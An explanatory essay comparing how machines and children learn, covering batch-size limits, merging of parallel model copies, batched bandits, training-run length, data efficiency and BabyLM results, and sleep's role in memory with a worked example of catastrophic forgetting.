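Up to 8,192 attempts, the sharing was close to perfect: eight times the batch meant an eighth of the updates and no extra practice. Beyond that, the model needed 60% more attempts. The hours rose for the last two rows because the same machines had more work to do. With enough additional machines, six updates could still have been faster than fifteen. (Li and colleagues checked the scores only at intervals, so the counts are approximate.)

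The six updates suggest that a broadly trained model may need very few sequential steps to improve at a particular skill, far fewer than the 10,000 in the conversation example. But the task was favourable because all the problems were available from the start and a computer could mark the answers. The result also depended on careful tuning. When the researchers doubled the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 attempts without changing the step size, the model needed 67% more practice and took longer to learn.

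The useful number of copies can differ even between skills within a single network. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) studies models that predict what people will do next in an online service. The critical batch was about 570 sequences by most measures, but only about a third of that when measured by accuracy at the very top of a ranked list. When training mixes subjects, as it does for Byrnes's ten copies, a batch size that suits one subject could be wasteful for another.

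### Copies that learn apart and merge later

The experiments above apply to copies that combine their gradients after every step. Byrnes's copies run separately for an hour, and each might take many steps in that time, so averaging their changes is no longer equivalent to training on one large batch.

Engineers have studied this case because constant sharing requires very fast connections between machines. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard and colleagues (2023) let eight copies of a language model take 500 steps each before sharing. Each time, the program averaged the eight accumulated changes, used the result to update a common set of weights, and restarted all the copies from those weights. The final model did as well as one trained with sharing at every step, with 500 times less communication. The method also worked well when the copies trained on different kinds of text.

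This comes close to a test of Byrnes's question, and the answer is nearly yes. The merged model was slightly worse than a single copy that took eight times as many steps in a row, and so needed eight times as long.

The approach has since worked on larger models. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles and colleagues, 2025) found that well-tuned DiLoCo improved relative to ordinary training as models grew. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-weight model, on machines on three continents.

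Merging copies only once, after each has finished learning, is harder. In *Model soups*, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) averaged the weights of several copies of one trained model after each had learned the same task with different settings. The averaged model was often more accurate than the best single copy. But these copies had all learned much the same thing, and averaging dilutes any lesson that only one copy has learned.

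Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, avoided this dilution by adding instead of averaging. They subtracted the starting weights from each specialist's weights to find what its training had changed, then added the changes from several specialists to the starting weights. The resulting model could do several tasks, but the changes can interfere with one another. Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, traced much of the damage to weights that two specialists had changed in opposite directions, and to small changes that mattered little to one specialist but weakened another's. Their method discards small changes and resolves each conflict in favour of the direction with the greater total change. It improved on earlier merging methods, but the merged models generally still performed worse than one model trained on all the tasks together.

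So Byrnes was right to make frequent merging a condition. Copies lose little if they merge their weights regularly. They lose more if each finishes its own training before they merge, especially if their subjects require conflicting changes to the same weights.

### Questions that depend on earlier answers

A batch can contain only questions chosen before it starts. When a good question depends on the last answer, the learner has to wait for that answer, however quickly it could merge what its copies have learned.

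Statisticians have studied how much such waiting harms learning in the multi-armed bandit, a problem named after slot machines. A learner chooses repeatedly among several options, such as different versions of an advertisement, without knowing the average reward of each. Its regret is the reward it loses by not picking the best option every time. In the batched version, the learner must make a whole set of choices before seeing any of the results. Cao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Best Arm Identification in Batched Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, give biological experiments and online marketing as examples, because both allow only limited time to wait for feedback.

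Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues analysed the case of two options in *Batched bandit problems* (2015). *Batched Thompson Sampling* (2021) describes their strategy as exploring and then committing. The learner tries both options equally often until one is clearly better. If neither is, it picks the one with the better average before the last round.

Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended the analysis to any number of options. Their learner tries all the remaining options equally in each round, then drops those that are clearly worse. With K options, T choices and M rounds, its worst-case regret grows roughly as

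√K · T^(1 / (2 − 2^(1−M)))

They also proved that no other strategy can do much better with the same number of rounds. For a million choices, leaving out √K and some slowly growing factors, the second part of the formula gives 1,000,000 for one round, 10,000 for two, about 2,700 for three and about 1,250 for five. A learner that saw every result before its next choice would get 1,000, so five rounds, with four chances to look at the results and change course, give nearly all the benefit of looking a million times.

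A stricter standard is how regret grows when the best option is ahead by a fixed margin. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) shows that a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of T is enough to match fully sequential learning up to a constant factor. If T is a million, its natural logarithm is about 14.

These results are encouraging for parallel practice, but bandit problems are unusually easy. The learner knows all its options from the beginning, and a result for one option means the same thing regardless of the results for the others. Feedback only helps the learner decide which options to try in its remaining attempts.

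Suppose a corridor has twenty locked doors, each with a keypad of ten buttons, one of which opens the door. Nobody can reach a keypad without opening the doors before it. Ten copies can get through in twenty rounds if each presses a different button and they share the results after every round. Ten thousand copies could do it in five rounds if each commits in advance to a different sequence of four buttons. Guaranteeing a finish in one round would take 10²⁰ copies. Each further cut in the number of rounds multiplies the copies required, so adding copies soon becomes impractical.

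Many subjects with prerequisites probably lie somewhere between the bandit and the corridor. A chemist may be able to test a thousand compounds at once, but not know which thousand to test next until the results arrive. Some steps that seem to require a sequence can also be done in parallel. A player who guesses a number between one and a million by repeatedly halving the range needs about twenty questions, each dependent on the previous answer. The player could instead ask for all twenty binary digits of the number in a single round.

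Written knowledge removes much of the waiting, because other people have already worked through the steps and recorded what worked. A language model can process a page on multiplication and a page on advanced algebra in the same batch. The model may learn little from the algebra until later, but it doesn't have to wait for anyone to discover the algebra. The need to learn in order is a bigger obstacle where the learner must find things out for itself, or where a teacher has to see its mistakes before choosing the next lesson.

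### How fast and how long a training run can be

Hardware also limits how short a training step can be. A language model consists of layers, and each needs the output of the one before it. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) identifies two sequences that extra chips cannot shorten: batches must be processed one after another, and each batch must pass through the layers in order.

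Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, shows how to estimate the limit. Each layer involves about two large multiplications, which the computers perform once on the way forward and again on the way back to compute the gradient. If the chips have to exchange results after each multiplication, then

shortest possible step = 4 × number of layers × communication delay

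With 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, this comes to about 4.3 milliseconds per step. At that speed, the 20,000 steps in the conversation example would take less than a minute and a half. Real steps take longer because the chips also have to do the arithmetic, but a ten-minute conversation is about 140,000 times as long as the minimum step time set by delay, so when a model learns from people, almost all the waiting happens during the conversations.

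The delay matters only for very large training runs. Larger models usually train on more text and therefore take more steps, which eventually no longer fit into the time available. Epoch AI puts the limit for three months of training with batches of 4 million tokens at a model with about 400 trillion weights, which would take 2 × 10³¹ arithmetic operations to train. Moving data between and within chips would begin to waste a lot of computing power much earlier, at around 2 × 10²⁸ operations, or about 400 times the largest run known in 2024.

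Larger batches would relax both limits by reducing the number of steps. If developers could enlarge their batches as quickly as the measurements by Zhang and colleagues suggest, efficiency would not start to fall until about 3 × 10³⁰ operations.

Developers also have economic reasons to limit how long a run lasts. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that training times for the largest language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and estimated that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. A developer that starts a long run commits to today's methods and chips, and a competitor that starts later with better ones can overtake it.

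A short calculation shows where the figure comes from. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and has to keep the methods and chips it starts with. If these improve at a continuous rate g, then starting t years before the deadline yields an effective amount of computation proportional to

t · e^(−gt)

This is largest when t = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that each year, better algorithms triple what a given amount of computation can achieve, and chips give 1.35 times as much computation for the same price. So g = ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4, and the best length is about 0.71 years. Epoch AI's central estimate is 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

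This limit is less strict than the one set by communication delay, because developers can add new chips during a run and can transfer trained weights to a new design, as OpenAI did with its Dota program. If progress slowed, longer runs would make sense again.

For skills with slow feedback, however, the limit on the length of a run allows few steps. In 8.6 months, a learner can take about 38,000 steps if each one depends on a ten-minute conversation, about 260 if results take a day, and 37 if they take a week. The Tencent model reached its target in six updates, so even 37 could be enough for a well-prepared model with a large batch and a clear score. A network that needed 10,000 steps, as in the conversation example, would take 27 years at one step a day.

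## Learning language: a child and a language model

A language model hardly has to wait for feedback when it trains on existing text. Nearly every child learns a language too, so language is a fairly direct way to compare a machine that practises in parallel with a person who cannot.

### Words, years and operations

Researchers estimate how many words a child hears by recording samples and extrapolating. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates that the people around a child produce between 100,000 and a million words a month, or between 6 million and 60 million by the age of five. Older children also read. The code for a later version of Frank's chart, posted as *Figure from Frank (2024) "Bridging the Data Gap"* (2024), adds 250,000 words of reading a week to the upper estimate, starting at age five. By twelve, the total is between about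 14 million and 235 million words.

BabyLM, an annual competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, uses a similar figure. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) limits the main track to 100 million words.

Language models are trained on far more words than this. Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights that Meta released in 2024, learned from 15 trillion tokens. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so that is roughly 11 trillion words. Someone reading them aloud at 150 words a minute, without stopping, would need about 143,000 years.

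AI companies rarely say how long their training runs last. According to gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, outsiders estimate that the largest runs take three to four months, or about a fortieth of the child's twelve years. Companies then spend more time on reinforcement learning.

The brain's computation is much harder to estimate, because neurons don't do arithmetic that anyone can count. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, judged that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to do what a brain does, with plausible values from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a person would have used about 4 × 10²³ operations by age 12 and roughly 10²⁴ by age 32, which is about a billion seconds.

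For a language model, the sum is simpler. Training takes about six operations per weight for every token: two to make the prediction and four to compute the gradient. For Llama 3 70B this gives

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ operations

Newer models generally use more computation, but less than many outsiders had assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI's proposal for limits on AI development. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took much less, as IT之家 (2026) reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that Anthropic later clarified that this total includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there pointed out that the largest Claude models may have used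 more, since Kaplan said only "most".

| Scale | Child at twelve | Language model | Model compared with child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 14–235 million words | 11 trillion words (Llama 3 70B) | 48,000–780,000 times as much |
| Wall-clock time | 12 years | 3–4 months (largest runs) | 36–48 times faster |
| Computation | About 4 × 10²³ operations | About 6 × 10²⁴ (Llama 3 70B) | About 17 times as much |
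| Computation | About 4 × 10²³ operations | Under 10²⁶ (most 2026 Claude models) | Under about 260 times as much |

A language model learns language in much less time than a child but needs vastly more text. The two are closer in the amount of computation they use, although the estimate for the brain is so uncertain that the gap could be even smaller or much larger. At the top of Carlsmith's range for the brain, a person has used 10²⁶ operations by age 32, which is Anthropic's ceiling for most of its 2026 models.

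Language models need far more text than children do, but they can still learn faster because they process it so quickly. If a child hears 100 million words in twelve years, a model that trains on 11 trillion words in three or four months takes in words four or five million times as fast. So although the model needs 110,000 times as many words, its training takes about a fortieth of the time.

These figures may also explain why the child needs fewer words. The brain has 4 × 10²³ operations available for 100 million words, which is about 7,000 times as much computation per word as Llama 3 70B had in training. Much of that computation goes into seeing, moving and everything else a child does. Still, a learner that does more with each word might need fewer of them, and several methods of training on scarce text rely on this idea.

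### Are models a millionth as efficient as people?

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI, writes that models are "1/1-millionth as sample efficient as humans during training", but gives no derivation. Patel offers the figure as a concession while summarising the optimists' case. They argue that a model is trained once and then used in billions of sessions, so inefficient training hardly matters if the model learns quickly within a session.

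The result depends on which child and which model one compares:

| Training text | Child who heard 14 million words | 100 million words | 235 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion tokens (Llama 3 70B) | 780,000 | 110,000 | 48,000 |
| 36 trillion tokens (Qwen3) | 1.9 million | 270,000 | 115,000 |
| 200 trillion tokens (illustrative) | 10 million | 1.5 million | 640,000 |

Qwen3 is a family of models released in 2025 by the Chinese company Alibaba. The last row is a guess for the newest models, because most of their makers keep the figure secret. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, mention in passing "hundreds of trillions of tokens" of training text. If that is right, it is reasonable to say that the largest models take in roughly a million times as much language as a child. Frank's 2023 estimate was lower, at 1,000 to 100,000 times as much,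 partly because models trained on less text then.

However, a fair measure of sample efficiency would compare learners at the same level of skill, and those in the table reach very different levels. Qwen3's text covers 119 languages and dialects. A large model can also write software, summarise case law and answer questions about chemistry, none of which a twelve-year-old could do after hearing 100 million words. Dividing 36 trillion by 100 million counts the data behind all these abilities as if it were needed for the single skill that the child has.

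Developers also use more text than they need for a given level of ability. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) found that a fixed amount of computation gives the best predictions when the model is trained on about 20 tokens per weight. For 70 billion weights, that would be 1.4 trillion tokens, but Llama 3 70B used more than ten times as many. Companies do this because a smaller model trained for longer can match a larger one and costs less to run. Patel and Han say that the newest models may exceed the recommended ratio by up to 100 times. This was sensible when text was plentiful and running costs were high, much like OpenAI's decision to discard its Dota games after one use.

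The tests differ as well. Frank pointed out that researchers tend to give models complex reasoning problems but give children simple tasks with plenty of help, which makes the children look relatively better. He still expected a gap to remain under fair testing, because adults pass most of the tests that researchers give models, despite having read and heard only a tiny fraction as much language as the models were trained on.

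So the figure of a million reflects how much text the largest models are trained on. The value of k for ordinary language ability alone must be lower, and to find it, researchers need to train models on much less text.

### What a word count leaves out

A child also has advantages that a word count leaves out. One is that a newborn's brain does not start from random connections. Frank's first explanation for the gap is that evolution gave infants either a basic grasp of objects and other people or a brain structure that acquires it quickly.

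The size of the human genome limits how detailed this inheritance can be. The genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, so it could hold at most about 0.8 gigabytes. The weights of Llama 3 70B take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Evolution therefore can't have supplied anything like a trained language model, and babies aren't born knowing words such as "spoon". But a better method of learning might fit into very little space, as the learning rule for an artificial network does. If such a method was the main thing evolution supplied, engineers would only have to discover it once.

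Children can also see and touch what people are talking about. By age twelve, a child who is awake fourteen hours a day has been awake for about 220 million seconds. The two optic nerves have roughly a million fibres each, so if each fibre carries roughly one byte per second, the eyes have sent the brain about 440 terabytes. The 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3 70B, at about four bytes each, come to 60 terabytes, so by this measure the child has had about seven times as much experience as the model.

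This comparison probably overstates the importance of sight. Most of what the eyes send is repetition, since a kitchen looks much the same from one second to the next, whereas a page of text already summarises somebody's experience. Children who are blind from birth also learn to talk fluently. Sight may still make some words much easier to learn, because a child who watches someone pour milk doesn't have to work out what "pour" means from thousands of sentences.

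The child also partly chooses what to learn. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) describes a toddler with a new toy, who may try it at random, copy another child, listen to an adult's instructions or stop and daydream about it. A model learns from the text its engineers select, in the order they supply it. Adults adapt to the child, too, by using simpler words and responding to what the child just said. Each such sentence may teach as much as many sentences from a website written for nobody in particular.

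If children's advantage comes mainly from a better learning method, engineers could copy that method and lower k for any subject. If it comes mainly from better lessons, machines would need such lessons too, and the best ones come from a person who is present and paying attention. Those lessons would lower k but hold s to about 1.

The gap in data does not prove that brains learn in a wholly different way. In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) accepts that AI systems train on vastly more data than any person encounters, but treats them as a natural provisional model of human learning because nobody has a well-developed theory of the mechanisms in people. Rothschild mainly argues that gradually correcting errors is powerful enough to produce language, good chess and much else. If people also learn this way, their better starting point and better lessons would have to explain much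 of the gap.

### Models that read as much as a child

The BabyLM competition tests how well a model can learn from about as much text as a child gets in words. Its stricter track allows only 10 million words. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that entrants may go through the text ten times but face no limit on computation. In 2023, before the first round had finished, Frank wrote that models trained on human amounts of text could at best produce incoherent autocomplete.

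The first results were better than that suggests, at least on the competition's own tests. Many of these tests measure grammar by giving the model two sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", and checking whether it assigns the correct one a higher probability. According to Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, the winning entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Many entrants had tried presenting the text in order from easy to hard, as schools do, but this mostly failed to help. (That is mild evidence against the idea that language has to be learned in sequence, although sorting sentences by difficulty is a crude imitation of a childhood.)

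*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) reported that entries which used more computation generally scored higher. The best entry trained a single network on the same sentences both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words. In a track for models that learned from pictures as well as text, no entry beat the organisers' baseline models. Pictures with captions are a poor substitute for sight, so this is little evidence about how children learn, but it shows that adding images doesn't automatically help a model.

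In the third round, some main-track entries beat the best methods of earlier years. Charpentier and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, found that scores no longer depended entirely on the amount of computation, and concluded that some methods bring gains beyond those from extra computation. The winner of the 10-million-word track on language tasks changed which words were hidden as training went on. A new track let small models learn from the feedback of larger ones, and its best entries also improved on earlier years. A small model with a large teacher gets some benefit from the trillions of words that the teacher was trained on.

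The 2026 round added a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese from 100 million words in total. According to its page on FriendliAI, one entry averaged about 45 to 47 overall, against 38.86 for the best baseline. These are the entrant's own figures at the time of submission. On pairs of sentences testing grammar, the model chose correctly 84.7% of the time in English, 92.4% in Dutch and 78.5% in Chinese, where guessing would give 50%. It did much worse on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, scoring about 57% to 58% in each language, where guessing would give 33%.

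These scores suggest that k varies a great deal between language skills. A model can learn much of a language's grammar from roughly as many words as a child hears, especially if it can read them ten times. Working out what sentences imply takes knowledge of the world, which a child picks up by living in it but a model must get from text. No model trained on 100 million words can yet hold a conversation like a twelve-year-old, so k for that skill is well above 1. It is probably well below a million, because the first models to converse fluently were trained on far less text than today's largest.

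### The stock of text, and ways to need less of it

Developers can make up for poor sample efficiency by training on more text, but the supply is limited. Epoch AI's most recent full estimate, from 2024, put the usable stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate is adjusted for quality and for training on good text more than once. Epoch AI expected developers to use up this stock between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Llama 3 70B was trained on about a twentieth of it, and a model trained on hundreds of trillions of tokens would be near the limit unless much of its text was repeated or artificial.

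Developers can still buy more computation, so researchers have looked for ways to use it to get more from each page of text. The simplest is to train on the same text more than once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) found that up to four passes were almost as good as the same amount of new text. Further passes helped less and less, because the model begins to memorise sentences instead of learning what they have in common. Patel and Han also note that dozens of passes through a small, carefully chosen collection give worse results than a larger collection of lower average quality.

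In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how well a model could do with unlimited computation but only 200 million tokens of text. This is about 150 million words, within the range a child encounters by age twelve. They found that the usual methods stopped helping once the model was too large or had seen the text too often. Raising the penalty on large weights to 30 times the usual setting made memorising harder and allowed larger models to keep improving.

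They then trained an ensemble, a group of networks with different random starting weights, and averaged the networks' predictions. Unrelated starting weights do no harm because the method combines only the answers. The networks tend to make different mistakes, which partly cancel. The researchers estimated that, together, the methods would need 5.17 times less data than the baseline for the same prediction error if computation increased until the improvements levelled off. They extrapolated this figure from a series of actual runs. They also trained a single network, an eighth of the ensemble's size, to imitate the ensemble, and this kept 83% of the benefit from ensembling.

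An ensemble is an unusual use of parallel copies because every network reads all the text instead of a share of it. The method therefore multiplies computation without adding experience, and it need not take longer, since the networks can train at the same time.

Another option is to do more computation on each word within one network. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* studies recursive models, which pass their input through the same layers several times and so compute for longer without needing more weights. Brains may also rework scarce experience, by replaying the day's events during sleep.

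Developers can also use one model to rewrite training text for another. The technical report for Kimi K2 (2025), a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes a small test comparing this with repeating the original text. A model trained ten times on the original passages answered 23.8% of a set of factual questions correctly, while one trained once on each of ten different rewordings answered 28.9%. Both trained on about the same amount of text, so the gain came from the varied wording. But rewording a page adds no new facts about the world unless the rewriting model supplies them from its own training. Patel and Han did not examine whether artificial text can enlarge a collection without harming the model, and regard this as a crucial question for future progress.

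Data efficiency has so far improved by much less than the gap with children. A fivefold improvement is impressive, but it would only narrow a 110,000-fold gap to 22,000-fold. These experiments were also small, and methods that help a model that has read 200 million tokens may help less when it has read 20 trillion.

### What has improved since 2019

Patel and Han tried to work out how much of the progress in learning from text came from better model designs and how much from better text. They trained small models on different combinations of published designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Better text let a model reach the same score with 12 times less computation, and better designs with 3.7 times less. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut the computation needed by a factor of about 44.

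The gain from text came partly from larger collections and partly from better filtering. In 2019, a standard collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. By 2025, engineers were training programs to predict which pages would improve a model and keeping only those. Filtering is somewhat like a child paying attention to one thing and ignoring another, except that people and their programs make the choice for the model in advance. Patel and Han caution that filtering may matter less for very large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well.

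Their factors measure savings in computation, and the saving in text is smaller. The number of operations depends on the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, so if a developer reduces both equally, cutting computation by a factor of 12 cuts the text by a factor of only about 3.5. The annual gains in algorithms that people cite as evidence of rapid progress have the same drawback, because a method can save a great deal of computation while the model still needs almost as much data as before.

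The same doubt applies to the most striking recent evidence. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the prediction error of OpenAI's models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on text from the company's software that it had kept out of training. The measure is log-perplexity, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a more recent model that began to produce important mathematical results scored about 0.76. With natural logarithms, the average uncertainty fell from that of choosing between 2.5 equally likely tokens to that of choosing between 2.1.

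The error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis by the AI evaluator METR. A drop of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the earlier rate and less than eight months at the later one.

A lower error means that a model predicts text better. A developer can achieve this by getting the model to learn more from each page or by training a larger model on more pages, and the error alone does not show how much text or computation the developer used. OpenAI attributes the faster fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computation, and only in small part to AI doing the research. Nobody outside the company can separate these causes without knowing how many tokens and operations went into each model.

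Part of the sudden acceleration may also be recovery from a stall. According to gw, OpenAI had failed for two years to make its initial training runs larger, and then applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing capacity within a few months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 had barely improved on GPT-4's error almost three years later, which fits this account. Mowshowitz also mentions reasons to doubt the measurement, including the small amount of test text and a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens.

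Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of the recent gains in ability came from better algorithms and not just from added computation, as IT之家 (2026) reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. This supports the idea that training is becoming more efficient, but efficiency here is again measured in computing operations. To find out whether the newest methods have also reduced the number of words a model needs, researchers would have to train models on a fixed amount of text, as in BabyLM.

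## What sleep does for learning

The factor of 1.5 that a machine gains by training all night rests on the assumption that a child's sleep adds nothing to learning. But many neuroscientists think the sleeping brain keeps working on what it learned during the day. If they are right, a machine that never sleeps may have to do that work in some other way.

### Replay and long-term memory

Some of the best evidence comes from rats. The hippocampus, a brain structure essential for forming new memories of events, contains cells that fire when the animal is in a particular place. *Sleep smart* describes how cells that fired together while a rat explored did so again when it slept, in the same order and in coordination with the cortex. Brain imaging shows signs of similar replay in people.

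On the usual account, the hippocampus records the day's events quickly and then replays them to the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Each replay slightly changes the connections there, until the memory no longer depends on the hippocampus. According to *Spindle-locked ripples mediate memory reactivation during human NREM sleep*, slow waves in deep sleep create brief periods when the cortex is easily excited. Bursts of faster activity, called spindles, fall within these periods, and still faster ripples from the hippocampus tend to fall within the spindles. Researchers think this timing helps a replayed memory reach the cortex when its connections can change most easily.

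Brain injuries also suggest that there are two memory stores. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) reviews the case of HM, a patient who had an operation that removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain. Afterwards, HM formed almost no new memories of events. He had also lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation, but older ones seemed intact. In some other patients, the memory loss reaches back 15 years or more, so the transfer between stores can take far longer than one night.

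Sleep may also weaken some connections. According to a theory described in *Sleep Deprivation and Memory* (Newbury, Crowley and colleagues, 2021), learning strengthens so many connections during the day that neurons start to respond to too many different inputs. The theory holds that during sleep, the connections used most strongly and consistently survive while others weaken, which leaves the brain able to learn again the next day.

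Researchers disagree about whether sleep itself consolidates memories (makes them stable and lasting). Abel, Nickl and colleagues (2023), in *The role of sleep for memory consolidation*, contrast the active view, that it does, with two others. On the passive view, sleep only shields memories from new experiences that would interfere with them. On the permissive view, the brain can consolidate memories whenever little new information is coming in, and sleep is the longest such period.

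### What a lost night costs

Newbury and colleagues combined 45 reports, covering 1,616 people, that compared a normal night's sleep after learning with a night awake. The sleepers' average memory score was higher by 0.277 standard deviations (Hedges' g), so the average sleeper outscored about 61% of the people who stayed awake. Correcting for unpublished negative results reduced the difference to 0.166 and the percentage to about 57%. The studies were also very small, and on average they had a 14% chance of detecting an effect of 0.277.

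Part of the effect may be tiredness during the test. The effect was 0.410 when people took the test straight after the sleepless night, but only 0.176 when they had at least one night to recover. It might also have shrunk because the brain did some of the missed consolidation on those later nights. Sleep loss impaired skills such as tapping out a sequence with the fingers more than memory for facts and events (0.449 against 0.218).

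Losing a night's sleep before learning did more harm, with a g of 0.621, or 0.463 after correction. Drowsiness could explain much of this, and computers don't get drowsy. But if the brain runs short of room for new memories by evening, a machine that learns continually might have a similar problem. Guttesen, Harrington and colleagues (2025), in *Does overnight memory consolidation support next-day learning?*, tested people after either a night's sleep or an ordinary day awake. The sleepers remembered more of the word pairs they had already learned, but were no better at learning new ones.

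For machines, a more important question is whether sleep stops new learning from damaging old memories. Abel and colleagues had 120 students learn 20 pairs of unrelated words until they recalled each pair correctly three times. Twelve hours later, after either a night's sleep or a day awake, half of each group learned new partners for the same first words. Among these students, those who had slept recalled 78% of the original pairs, and those who had stayed awake recalled 54%. Among students who had no new pairs to learn, recall was 97% after sleep and 95% after a day awake.

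This confirmed a well-known 2006 result from only 48 people. However, Bailes, Caldwell and colleagues (2020), in *Does sleep protect memories against interference?*, had failed to replicate a follow-up to it. They tested 97 people, enough for an 89% chance of detecting the effect reported earlier, and found that learning new pairs harmed memory about as much after sleep as after a day awake. Abel and colleagues still regard the question as open. In their own experiment, students who learned no new pairs scored so close to 100% that any benefit of sleep in that group would have been hard to see. This could make sleep seem to protect specifically against interference.

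The evidence for some striking claims about sleep has weakened too. Harlow, Jané and colleagues (2023), in *Memory retention following acoustic stimulation in slow-wave sleep*, reviewed attempts to improve memory by playing bursts of noise during deep sleep. The estimated benefit was 0.99 standard deviations in 2013 and shrank steadily in later years. *Future-relevant memories are not selectively strengthened during sleep* reports a failure to replicate the finding that sleep strengthens memories more if a person expects to need them.

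Growing evidence suggests that awake brains do some of the same work. *Should we all just take 10?* pooled 51 experiments and found that a short rest after learning helped people remember, and *Resting States and Memory Consolidation* put the benefit at 0.38 standard deviations in healthy people. *Constricted pupil states index neural replay during wakeful rest in humans* (Dash, Claudino and colleagues, 2026) detected replay in 25 people during pauses in practising a sequence of movements. People with more replay made larger gains over the pauses early in learning. These findings fit the permissive view fairly well, but they don't show that a short rest can replace a night's sleep.

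Sleep probably helps memory, but the measured benefit of a single night is modest. Nobody can say how many of the eight hours go into learning, because sleep has other functions and no experiment can keep people awake for years.

### Why fast learning overwrites old knowledge

McClelland and colleagues argued that the brain needs two stores because writing each day's lessons straight into the neocortex would destroy much of what was already there. They based the argument on artificial neural networks, which have this problem.

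The cause is that one weight can affect many skills. Suppose a tiny network predicts whether a bird can fly. It has one weight for each of four features, and its answer is the sum of the weights for the features present. A positive answer means the bird flies, and a negative one means it doesn't. Robins have a red breast, feathers and a beak, and their right answer is +1. Penguins have feathers, a beak and flippers, and their right answer is −1. All the weights start at zero. For each bird, training changes the weights of the features present by equal amounts until the answer is right.

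| | After robins | After robins, then penguins | After mixed practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for red breast | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Weight for feathers | 0.33 | −0.22 | 0 |
| Weight for beak | 0.33 | −0.22 | 0 |
| Weight for flippers | 0 | −0.56 | −1 |
| Answer for robins | 1 | −0.11 | 1 |
| Answer for penguins | 0.67 | −1 | −1 |

After the lesson on robins, the network wrongly predicts that penguins can fly. The lesson on penguins corrects this, but mostly by changing weights that the network also uses for robins, so it now predicts that robins can't fly. This loss of earlier learning is called catastrophic forgetting. The network had room for both facts, as the last column shows, but nothing in the second lesson preserved what it had learned in the first.

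Alternating between the two birds solves the problem. Each correction still undoes part of the previous one, but less of it each time, and after five rounds the answer for robins is back to 0.96. If training continues, the weights settle at the values in the last column, where feathers and beaks don't affect the answer because both birds have them. However, the network needs several rounds to learn what it could have learned about penguins in one round by training on them alone.

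McClelland and colleagues ran a larger version of this experiment on a network already trained on simple facts about plants and animals. When they trained it only on the facts that penguins swim and don't fly, it learned them quickly but began to apply them to other animals and, to some extent, even plants. When they mixed the penguin facts in with the old material, the network learned them more slowly and forgot almost nothing.

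They also discuss a network that learned two word lists much like the ones Abel's students studied. The first list had pairs such as locomotive–dishtowel, and the second had pairs such as locomotive–banana. The network forgot almost all of the first list before it could recall any pair from the second. People who learned both lists still remembered more than half of the first.

A more general reason for learning slowly is that any single experience is a small and possibly misleading sample of the world. A learner that adjusts its weights a little each time approximates an average over many experiences, while one that makes large adjustments is influenced too much by the latest. But an animal also needs to remember where it met a predator after seeing it once. The proposed solution is to have both a slow learner and a fast one. The hippocampus stores single events quickly, using patterns of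 activity that overlap very little, and later replays them to the neocortex mixed in with other experience. McClelland and colleagues thought that this replay happened during sleep, and also when people deliberately rehearse something or reminisce.

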